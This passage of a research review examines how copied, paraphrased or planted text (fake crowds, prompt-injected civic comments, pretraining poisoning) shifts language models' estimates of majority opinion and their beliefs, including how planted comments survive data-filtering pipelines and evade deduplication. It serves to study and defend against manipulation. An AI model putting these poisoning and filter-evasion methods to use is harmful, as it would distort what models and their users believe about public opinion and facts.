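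A reader rarely knows ρ and has to estimate it. Suppose that either 60% or 40% of a town supports the bypass, that both are equally likely, and that ten posts all support it. If ten random residents wrote them, the odds in favour of 60% are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If they are copies of one post, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Even a small doubt about independence removes most of the evidence that unanimous posts provide. If the reader starts with a 1% suspicion that the posts are copies, the odds fall from 58 to 1 to about 3 to 1, because ten copies always agree and ten independent residents seldom would.

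Copying also leaves traces. *Data Fusion* (2015), on merging conflicting databases, proves that under its model one source is more likely to have copied another when more of the values they share are false. Two sources may agree on a correct date because each looked it up, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Opinions have no correct value, so a reader would have to rely on other signs, such as a recurring odd phrase or accounts that always post together.

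Independence also means something different for estimating majority opinion than for judging facts. If ten thousand people sign the same petition, their signatures do little to show that its claims are true, but they do show that ten thousand people were willing to endorse it. A reader who discards repeated wording would undercount the signers, but would count every member of a fake crowd if a language model had worded each post differently. Experiments on facts can therefore show how sensitive models are to repetition, but not whether they count people correctly.

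### Estimating opinion in a group after hearing it talk

Only *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* directly measures a majority estimate. In each of its 100 scenarios, twenty AI agents running on the same model discuss a policy, such as a neighbourhood ban on petrol leaf blowers. The prompts give sixteen agents private reasons to oppose the policy and four agents reasons to support it. The opponents' prompts also describe signs that everyone else approves, and tell these agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Eight randomly chosen agents speak in each of two rounds. In the runs with three of the models, each opponent then had to estimate, in private, what percentage of the group privately opposed the policy, for which the correct answer was always 80%.

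| Model | Opponents who did not voice opposition | Statements voicing opposition (approximate) | Average estimate of private opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 29% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 10% | 49.4% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 5% | 41.7% |

The middle column is a rough calculation from the first column, assuming that four fifths of the speakers were opponents. The estimates were 14 to 38 points too low, and they were lowest for the model whose agents hid their opposition most often. But they were nearly 40 points higher than the opposition the agents had heard, so the agents did not simply count voices. They may have allowed for social pressure, assumed that others shared their own view, or stayed near the middle of the scale. The design cannot separate these explanations.

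It also doesn't show how much the discussion contributed, because there is no estimate from before the discussion and the prompt had already hinted that most people approved. Removing that hint reduced conformity by only 3.2 points on average across eight models, but that test measured what agents said in public, not their estimates. One published figure must also be wrong, because only 0.1% of the Kimi agents reportedly put opposition below half, which is impossible if the average was 41.7%. An agent playing a nervous employee is also in a different situation from a chatbot that reads a comment thread and has to say what most people think. A closer test would show a model the same thread with and without planted comments and ask for percentages. None of the studies described here did this.

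The researchers also had one agent break the silence. When it said that several people had privately shared its concerns, open opposition rose sharply in 64% of GPT-4o groups and 47% of Llama 3.3 groups. When it instead cited an anonymous poll showing 80% opposition, open opposition rose sharply in only 25% and 36%, respectively. Kimi groups never changed. The agents heard about the poll from only one speaker, and the study measured what they said rather than what they estimated majority opinion to be. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a poll figure always influences models more than conversation does.

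### Copies, rewordings and separate reports

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models mistake copies for confirmation. The researchers wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could not know the answers, and presented each claim in news reports from invented outlets. Four models judged whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the percentage they accepted with reports.

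| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three different wordings | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

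The two small models treated three copies under different outlet names as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like a careful reader, because identical copies did not significantly raise its acceptance rate. But different wordings raised it to 100%, and a language model can produce those at almost no cost. Pro also overcorrected when given the note. It accepted a single report 64% of the time, and three copies carry the same evidence, but with the note it never accepted the copies.

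Adding copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten copies, it fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and to 50% for phi4, in phi4's case partly because its answers sometimes ran past the length limit. Acceptance was about the same for true and false claims about invented people, as expected when the reports are the only evidence.

Software that looks for similar text can remove plain copies before a model reads them. In a sample of 200,000 real news articles, the software that Metales and colleagues used linked 19% to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly for innocent reasons such as news agency stories and shared ownership. It missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded, and the result was the same for three different rewording models. A second filter, which checks whether a later report adds any new names, recognised most of the rewordings. With both filters, phi4's acceptance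 of false claims fell from about 60% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewordings, but only to 34% when the rewordings included invented details. The researchers have no solution for sources that coordinate without copying one another, such as a synthetic crowd whose posts are each written from scratch by a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that models, especially the more accurate ones, tend to make the same mistakes, so using several models to write the posts would not make them independent either.

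Some models respond to whether reports are independent when the prompt states where each one came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models conflicting reports and identified the original observation behind each. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed its choices by 2 percentage points, and adding a second messenger who passed on the same observation changed them by 6. Giving the second messenger a separate observation made a difference of 59 points, compared with 75 for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. A careful reader would behave in roughly the same way, but the models' behavior isn't consistent across prompts. In a different set of prompts, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point.

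Telling a model to count each source only once can make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues built puzzles with two sources that each issued three reports, and gave the models all the numbers they needed to calculate the correct probability. In some puzzles, the three reports from one source made their errors independently, so each contained new information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 of these cases, and their answers got worse. Their error grew by almost exactly the amount that the rule itself introduces, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction here, but it did better when the three reports were exact copies. Current models can evidently handle this kind of arithmetic when someone tells them how the reports are related, but a comment thread doesn't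 include that information.

### Repetition against source quality

A model could also discount a fake crowd because its members are poor sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, and measured how source labels changed the probability of each answer. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured accounts with more followers, and a campaign can buy followers.

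Repetition reversed this order. The researchers set a government source against social media accounts in three ways:

- Two accounts each presented the same table. The answer probabilities shifted towards the accounts by 33.9 points on average, compared with a single account.
- One account presented its table twice. The shift was 30.0 points, although nobody new had spoken.
- Both accounts appeared above a single copy of the table. The shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government.

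Most of the effect therefore came from repeated text rather than from additional people. The models erred in both directions, giving weight to a repeated voice and very little to a real second one. Telling them to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original order. Fine-tuning one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed nearly 80% of the effect. Zhang and colleagues measured an effect of 2 points for a repeated report, and the difference is probably due in part to the format. Schuster and colleagues tested older models that had to answer without reasoning, from tables that gave no history of the evidence.

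Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the *illusory truth effect*, in which a statement seems truer to someone who has seen it before. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) was the first to test for the effect in a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which rated statements as truer when it had already seen them in the prompt. Its ratings of how interesting or important the statements were did not change significantly, so repetition had not simply raised every rating. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) repeated the test with several models in simulated social media settings. The effect depended on the model, so the result for text-davinci-003 is a poor guide to how current models behave.

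Models can often identify a bad source but still use it. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from encyclopedias to anonymous conspiratorial rants, and told models to ignore anything untrustworthy. When only a rant contained the answer, OpenAI's o3 repeated it every time, GPT-4o 99% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47%. When an encyclopedia article gave a different answer, the error rates fell to 2%, 11% and 3%. In a third task, models wrote a summary from both documents, and the rant influenced 42% of o3's summaries. These models relied on the better source when they had to choose between two answers, but mostly used the rant's answer when it was the only one. If majority estimates work the same way, planted claims should have the most effect on questions that no pollster has asked.

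Fabricated polls may be especially effective. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that six models could recognise made-up statistics in isolation. But when the same models combined several sources into one estimate, they gave statistically impossible confidence intervals as much weight as valid ones. The weight depended on whether the text read like professional analysis. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in twelve models. On logic problems, the models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers that they had rejected when asked to check them. Wrong answers were also more persuasive when the model already considered them likely. By analogy, a majority should be easier to fake for a view that already sounds popular, though these studies did not test this.

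Models also respond to how well supported a claim appears to be. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took exam questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models switched more often when the sentence cited a credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or several independent sources that agreed, than when it gave the user's own belief. They also switched more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90%. This is sensible if the source is described accurately, but the models could not check that. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, however, falsely describing identical copies as independent reports did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

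Making models harder to sway can also make them less responsive to credible sources. In a mixed set of questions, where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion in 21% of cases when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98% of cases. Opus 5 would presumably be harder to mislead with a fake crowd, but also slower to accept a genuine new poll. Prompts designed to reduce deference to users also reduced the influence of credible sources.

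### Planted comments in summaries of citizens' views

Some public consultations use language models to turn many comments into one statement of what the group thinks. That statement serves as an estimate of majority opinion, and anyone who can comment can try to influence it. In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) used comments from a British experiment in which small groups had answered policy questions. They replaced one of the three to six comments in each group with text written to steer the summary, then recorded whether the position of the model's statement (agree, disagree or ambiguous) changed. They tested three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B.

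Statements changed most often when the group was evenly divided. They were more stable when there was a clear majority, and text arguing against that majority disrupted them more than text supporting it. Part of this pattern follows from counting. In a group of five that splits three to two, replacing one supporter with an opponent reverses the majority, so an accurate summary should change too. The experiment compared the altered groups with the originals, not with groups in which an ordinary opposing comment took the same place. Its results therefore combine the effect of one changed vote with the effect of text aimed at the model.

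The defence removed suspicious comments, reduced the rest to a position and a list of reasons, and trained the model to report the balance correctly. When there was a clear majority, almost all the remaining errors were ambiguous statements rather than reversals. When groups were evenly divided, the defended model still sometimes reported agreement or disagreement where there was neither. The filter looks for text written to manipulate the model, but a synthetic crowd could submit ordinary, polite comments that all favour one side, and a model trained to report the balance would then report that false balance.

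### Why reading effects do not prove training effects

Text in a prompt can also change the positions models take. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models long political texts. The models' stated positions changed in 7 to 27% of cases, with Grok 4 changing most. These positions were the models' own preferences, not estimates of what others think, and the changes occurred within a single session. The models' parameters had not changed, so a new conversation without those texts would start from the original positions.

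Planted text could be more or less effective in training than in a prompt. A model given three reports in one prompt can compare their wording, outlets and dates. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that in pretraining, models mostly learn from documents without information about their origin, and often from one at a time. A model that discounts copies in a prompt might therefore still absorb them in training, unless it also learns during training which sources are reliable. On the other hand, three planted reports may be the only text on a subject in a prompt, which puts *s* in the counting formula close to 1, but they could be a tiny fraction of the relevant training text. Developers also remove many duplicates before training, and post-training can weaken the effect of any planted text that remains.

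When one model selects the text another learns from, its reading errors can become training errors. Metales and colleagues simulated this with a judge model that read incoming news and decided which claims a second model should learn. Copied reports led the judge to accept false claims. Showing it only one report from each group of detected copies reduced the share of copied falsehoods it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

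## Measurements of training data: how much manufactured opinion gets in

Most text on the web never reaches a language model in training, because developers discard pages at several stages. A campaign to change a model's estimate of majority opinion has to get its text through every stage. That text also has to survive at about the same rate as genuine opinions on the same question, since a filter that removed nine tenths of both would leave their balance unchanged.

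### From web page to training text

The usual pipeline starts with a *crawl*, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new snapshot of billions of pages several times a year. *Text extraction* then strips out menus and code to leave the main text. Simple rules then drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols, a language filter keeps the languages the developer wants, and a quality filter scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles. *Deduplication* removes copies and can happen at different points in the pipeline. Some developers finally have a language model rewrite the remaining pages in cleaner prose.

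None of these steps checks whether the writer of a text holds the view it expresses.

### How many planted comments survive

Graf and colleagues followed planted text through this pipeline. They used reader comments because anyone can post them on other people's pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with planted questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the copies through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset from the Allen Institute for AI.

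| Stage | Share that passes | Left from a million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the extracted comments, so a comment planted on a page picked at random has about a 0.13% chance of getting through (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). Most such pages have no comments or are not in English. An attacker could instead choose English pages with comments. If those pages pass the other filters at the average rate, about one planted comment in ten would get through (0.719 × 0.288 × 0.471).

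Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. Planted comments could therefore affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes, but only if the attacker posted on every page in the crawl that has comments. In a separate count, 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Limiting the attack to those pages would cut the 0.13% to about 0.03%. The share could be lower still, because some sites block bots in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal.

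The comparison is also rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Filtering removes most pages, so the planted share of the final dataset would be higher than 0.13%. But the comparison counts documents rather than words, and a comment of under 40 words adds far less text than an encyclopedia article.

The low survival rate of planted comments gives majority estimates only limited protection, because the filters remove real comments almost as often. They passed 7.2% of the original comments and 5.5% of the planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. If 30% of the comments on a question were planted, filtering at these rates would lower the planted share only to about 25%.

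The quality filter scores writing quality and does not check facts. A page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored far above the threshold. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived. The revisions didn't significantly improve survival, probably because the filters score whole pages and a comment is a small part of one.

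Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Planted claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65% of the documents, while planted strings of random characters, meant to sabotage a model, survived in 1%. The encyclopedic style might make a planted opinion look more authoritative than the original comment, though they did not test this.

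Advertisements did not get into the training data. Advertising networks usually load an ad only when someone opens the page, so the saved pages mostly contained empty ad slots. The researchers found no text ads in more than a million of these slots. They also visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does load ads, and none of the text it captured came from an advertiser.

These estimates are limited because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and tested only one open pipeline. Even if text gets into the training data, their training runs suggest it may have little effect after post-training.

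### Why paraphrased crowds get past deduplication

Deduplication software looks for shared wording. For TildeOpen, their model for 34 European languages, Bergmanis and colleagues used a program that splits each paragraph into overlapping runs of five words. It marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its runs have appeared before, and marks a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs are.

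A 20-word paragraph contains 16 five-word runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, and the program still detects the copy because 11 of the 16 (69%) are unchanged. Changing two words that are far enough apart alters ten runs and leaves only 38% unchanged, so the program no longer detects the copy. A full paraphrase may share no runs with the original. For example, "Most people here think the bypass would ruin the village" and "Nearly all of my neighbours are against the new road" have none in common, though they make the same claim about majority opinion.

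Even exact copies sometimes survive deduplication. Graf and colleagues tested a deduplication step that compares whole documents, and it made no difference to their results, presumably because each planted comment sat on a different page. Bergmanis and colleagues relied on whatever the original curators had removed from the English data, because it was too large to run their own program on. The curators of FineWeb, a large open dataset built from Common Crawl, remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can be counted several times. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. Removing duplicates across crawls would have left 58 million.

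Software that compares meaning instead of wording would catch more paraphrases, but it would also reduce many sincere objections from a town's residents to one. Telling real residents from synthetic commenters requires information about accounts, timing and origin, most of which is lost when a pipeline converts pages to plain text.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Researchers estimate the machine-written share of the web with detectors. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Both kinds miss some machine text and flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that machines wrote. If a detector flags a share *f* of pages, catches a share *d* of machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share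 *e* of human ones, the true share is

θ = (*f* − *e*)/(*d* − *e*)

For example, if a detector catches 72% of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages and flags 27% of all pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or one third.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) produced the most thorough estimate, using a more elaborate version of this correction. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, they sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026. They treated detector flags on pages crawled before 2022 as false alarms, because language models had written almost nothing on the web by then. They also used labelled test sets to estimate how much machine text the detectors miss. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage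 points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

The share of machine text was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages without English. The second figure is less certain, since the only detector used on those pages caught 36% of the machine text in a multilingual test set. The share was higher on websites that few others link to (27.5%) than on the most central ones (11.6%), and lowest on US government and university sites, at around 6%.

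Pew Research Center's figure for English pages is much lower. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) flagged 10% of English pages from July 2026, using one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used. They did not correct for detector errors, but doing so would raise the figure only to 13%, assuming a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the share they flagged on .com sites in 2021. To match 33%, their detector would have to catch only about 28% of machine-written pages. That is possible if they used a stricter cutoff, as their low false-alarm rate suggests, and if many pages were only lightly edited by a model. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with under 500 characters of text. Until someone reconciles the two estimates, a fair summary is that somewhere between a tenth and a third of English pages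 are machine-written.

Among recently published pages the share is higher, because no chatbot could have written the old ones:

- Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine writing in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random subset.
- Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford put the share at about 35% of new English-language websites by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.
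- The marketing firm Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and lists. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that primarily machine-written articles have made up around half of new ones since early 2025.

The share of AI-generated text on social media depends on the platform and the length of the post. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that Pangram, a company that sells detection software, flagged as AI-generated one in four posts of more than 250 words across five platforms and 41% of those on LinkedIn, but only 2% of replies on Reddit. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* explains that the million posts came from people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share what it scanned, so they were not a random sample. An earlier academic estimate,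 cited in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), is that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024 were AI-generated.

Low figures for short posts may be too low. Pangram left out anything under 50 words. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used a different detector, which needs at least 200 characters, and found that it missed text from most modern models when that text was written as comments. A synthetic crowd would probably post short comments, so nobody has a good estimate of its size.

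None of these figures measures manufactured opinion. They include a roofing company's chatbot-written home page, which doesn't affect any estimate of majority opinion, but exclude comments that people are paid to write, which do affect such estimates. They also include views that people really hold but used a chatbot to phrase.

On LinkedIn at least, politics seems to make up little of the machine-written text. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored almost a million posts of at least 50 words and ranked authors by how much they seemed to rely on AI. In the top fifth, 1.6% of posts were about politics, compared with 5.9% in the bottom fifth. The heaviest users also posted more often (5.3 times in nine months, compared with 3.9) and at greater length (173 words, compared with 144), so each wrote roughly 1.6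 times as much text. Chatbots may therefore widen the gap between corpus share and population share even when every author is sincere. But AI may not have caused the difference in output, since people who post a lot may be more likely to use it.

The machine-written share of the web is thus a poor substitute for *s* in the counting formula, because *s* could be well below 24% on most political questions and far above it on one that a campaign has targeted.

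### Whose opinions the datasets contain

Another approach is to measure the balance of opinion in training data directly, regardless of who wrote it. Ceron and colleagues sampled 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, four for pretraining and two for post-training. Two language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and the study used the same model's label whenever they disagreed. On news articles already labelled by people, this method correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it probably understates how far left-leaning text outnumbers right-leaning text.

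Few documents leaned either way. In Dolma 3, 3.8% leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. An estimate of public opinion based only on counting these documents would put 64% of people with a political leaning on the left. The post-training datasets contained less political text (2.5% of documents on average, compared with 5.4% in pretraining data), but it was more lopsided, with four to six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

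To compare the data with the models' answers, the researchers chose eight policy directions, such as stricter migration rules or more social welfare. Another language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each direction. The score for a dataset was

(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. With 60 in favour and 40 against, the score is 0.2. The models' own stances came from 239 statements that European voting-advice websites had used. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, in 72 different wordings.

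The correlation of 0.88 between datasets and models is an average. Individual correlations range from 0.66 to 0.96, and the lowest, for the oldest model, was not statistically significant. The four pretraining datasets correlated even more strongly with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model would match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a particular dataset shaped a particular model. It also doesn't show how much of the political text was manufactured, because the labels describe a document's position and not its author.

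State media are easier to trace because they publish under known web addresses. Li and colleagues matched the addresses of outlets that governments own or strongly influence against the FineWeb datasets. These outlets supplied only 0.2 to 0.6% of English pages per crawl, but 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Nearly 60% of those pages came from outlets whose governments control what they publish. A high share does not always mean propaganda, since the 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk pages that came from state media were all from editorially independent broadcasters. Counting official outlets also misses less visible state influence, and other researchers have found Chinese state-coordinated text in multilingual training data.

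Independent publishers can unintentionally raise the share of propaganda in training data by withdrawing their own text. Among English state media pages, the proportion from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, which began in 2024, to publishers that opted out of web crawling. The number of pages from independent outlets fell sharply, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The percentages depend on how outlets are classified, and with labels from 2022 the proportion rose from 33% to 82%.

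### Choosing what to leave out

Graf and colleagues propose defences based on where text comes from. Developers could strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that let people post without an account, and compare snapshots of a page to find newly added comments. These rules don't depend on what a comment says, so they aren't designed to favour any side. But comments are one of the few places where ordinary people's opinions enter the data. Without them, a model would learn about public opinion mainly from journalists, organisations and companies, and its estimates of majority opinion could get worse.

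Developers could also remove whatever a detector flags. With the error rates in the earlier example, this would cut a machine-written share from one third to about one eighth. But it would remove the views of people who had a chatbot polish their writing. Campaigns could also test their posts against public detectors before publishing them.

Bergmanis and colleagues went further and removed Russian documents on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics. They also blocked known propaganda sites in every language, partly because EU law requires it. In Russia, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine face up to 15 years in prison, and the state also punishes public support for LGBT rights. They therefore argue that one-sided text on these subjects comes "not from organic societal consensus but from legal suppression of the alternatives".

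This is a good reason not to judge Russian opinion by the balance of Russian text, since a model that counted posts would treat silence as agreement. But deleting the text does not reveal what silent people think. Because the filter worked by subject, it would also have removed independent polls, opposition journalism and posts by Russian speakers abroad, which are the best evidence of dissent in Russian. What the model learns about Russian opinion on the war then comes largely from text in other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost public discussion, such as forum posts. They did not train an unfiltered version for comparison or test the model for political bias, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

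Developers who filter this way also decide whose opinions count. Bergmanis and colleagues kept text on the same subjects in the other 33 languages, on the grounds that media in those languages allow a range of views. Figures from Li and colleagues make that distinction look less clear. State media supplied 1.0% of Russian pages, but 3.4% of Turkish pages and 5.1% of pages in Cyrillic Serbian. Most of the Turkish state-media pages and nearly all of the Serbian ones came from government-controlled outlets. These figures don't measure censorship of ordinary citizens, which was the main argument for the Russian filter, but they suggest that a consistent rule would have affected other languages too. A developer in Moscow who made different assumptions about who is free to speak could use the same reasoning to exclude Ukrainian text.

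Blocking known propaganda sites is easier to defend, because it removes what particular organisations publish but keeps other people's views on the same subjects. Ceron and colleagues recommend that developers document the political content of their data instead of trying to balance it. They consider real neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including ones that violate human rights, such as defences of Nazism. Bergmanis and colleagues described their filters and their reasons, so others can dispute them. Most commercial developers do not describe theirs, so outsiders cannot tell which opinions have been removed.

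## Controlled training experiments: does planted text change the trained model?

### Brand preferences planted in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to plant text in a language model's pretraining data and check whether the effect survived post-training. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted. The planted text consisted of short invented chats in which a user asked for a comparison and the assistant always favoured the same side. Fifty of the comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the researchers picked the favoured brand at random. The other fifty were factual, and the assistant always gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. In one factual comparison about people's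 behaviour, the assistant said that people make more searches a day on Yahoo than on Google.

The researchers then post-trained the models on example conversations and marked pairs of answers, but the models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper gives the size of this bias only in graphs. In one example, the post-trained model with 7 billion parameters answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both states to support this.

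The score behind these results is based on the probabilities a model assigns to prepared answers, not on what it writes. For each comparison, the researchers took ten questions that they had kept out of the training data and compared the model's probabilities for two answers, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the brands swapped. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the answer favouring the planted side is more probable, whether slightly or by a factor of a hundred. It therefore shows how often a model leans towards the planted side but not how strongly, and a model that leans one way may still write a balanced answer.

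Graf and colleagues used this kind of score in their own training runs, for three of the same brand pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained a separate model for every combination of brand pair, dose, text format and model size. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models favoured the planted brand than clean models of the same size did. In the runs shown, the planted text looked like a chat, and the doses are shares of all pretraining tokens.

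| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% | Post-trained, 0.01% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

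At the highest dose, the planted text moved base models of every size by about 20 points. Post-training removed more of this effect in larger models, leaving 40% of it in the smallest and 14% in the largest. In the largest model, increasing the amount of planted text a hundredfold made almost no difference after post-training. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each of the three brand pairs, so a difference of 2 or 3 points amounts to one or two questions and may be noise.

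Graf and colleagues also tried two less conspicuous formats. One marked the question and answer with "Q" and "A", and the other had no labels, which makes it the closest of the three to an ordinary web comment. All three formats had similar effects before post-training. After post-training, at the highest dose, the largest model shifted by 2.2 points with the "Q" and "A" format and by −0.3 points with the unlabelled one. In the smallest model, however, the unlabelled text had the largest remaining effect (9.0 points), so format alone doesn't determine how much of the effect survives post-training.

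### Why the two studies disagree about persistence

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of "persistent". Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if they can measure any difference from a clean model after post-training. By that standard, some of the small effects in the table might count as persistent too.

The most obvious differences between the studies don't explain the rest, because they should have made the effect smaller in the models of Zhang and colleagues. Those models went through an additional step of post-training, which should have removed more of the bias. Most of them were also larger, and in the runs by Graf and colleagues larger models kept less of the effect. Zhang and colleagues also apparently divided their 0.1% dose among a hundred comparisons, which leaves about 0.001% for each, whereas Graf and colleagues used their whole dose on a single brand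 pair.

The planted text and the post-training data are more plausible causes. Zhang and colleagues wrote their chats in the formats of five existing assistants, and this variety may have helped the model apply the planted preference in a sixth format. The two teams also post-trained on different collections of conversations, and a larger or more varied collection could remove more of what a model learned earlier. Neither team varied these factors, so the cause remains unknown.

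Developers of commercial chatbots post-train much more extensively than either team did. If the effect depends mainly on the amount of post-training, the small effects that Graf and colleagues found are the better guide to what users would notice. But commercial models are also many times larger than any model in these experiments, and a trend between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters may not hold at that size.

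### Text added after the original training

Developers also update existing models by continuing their pretraining on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when some of that text is false. They further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The texts imitated news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other styles. A fixed fraction gave a plausible wrong answer, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah. This fraction is a corpus share, because all the texts were about the tested facts. The doses in the pretraining studies are shares of all text on every subject, so the two percentages are not comparable.

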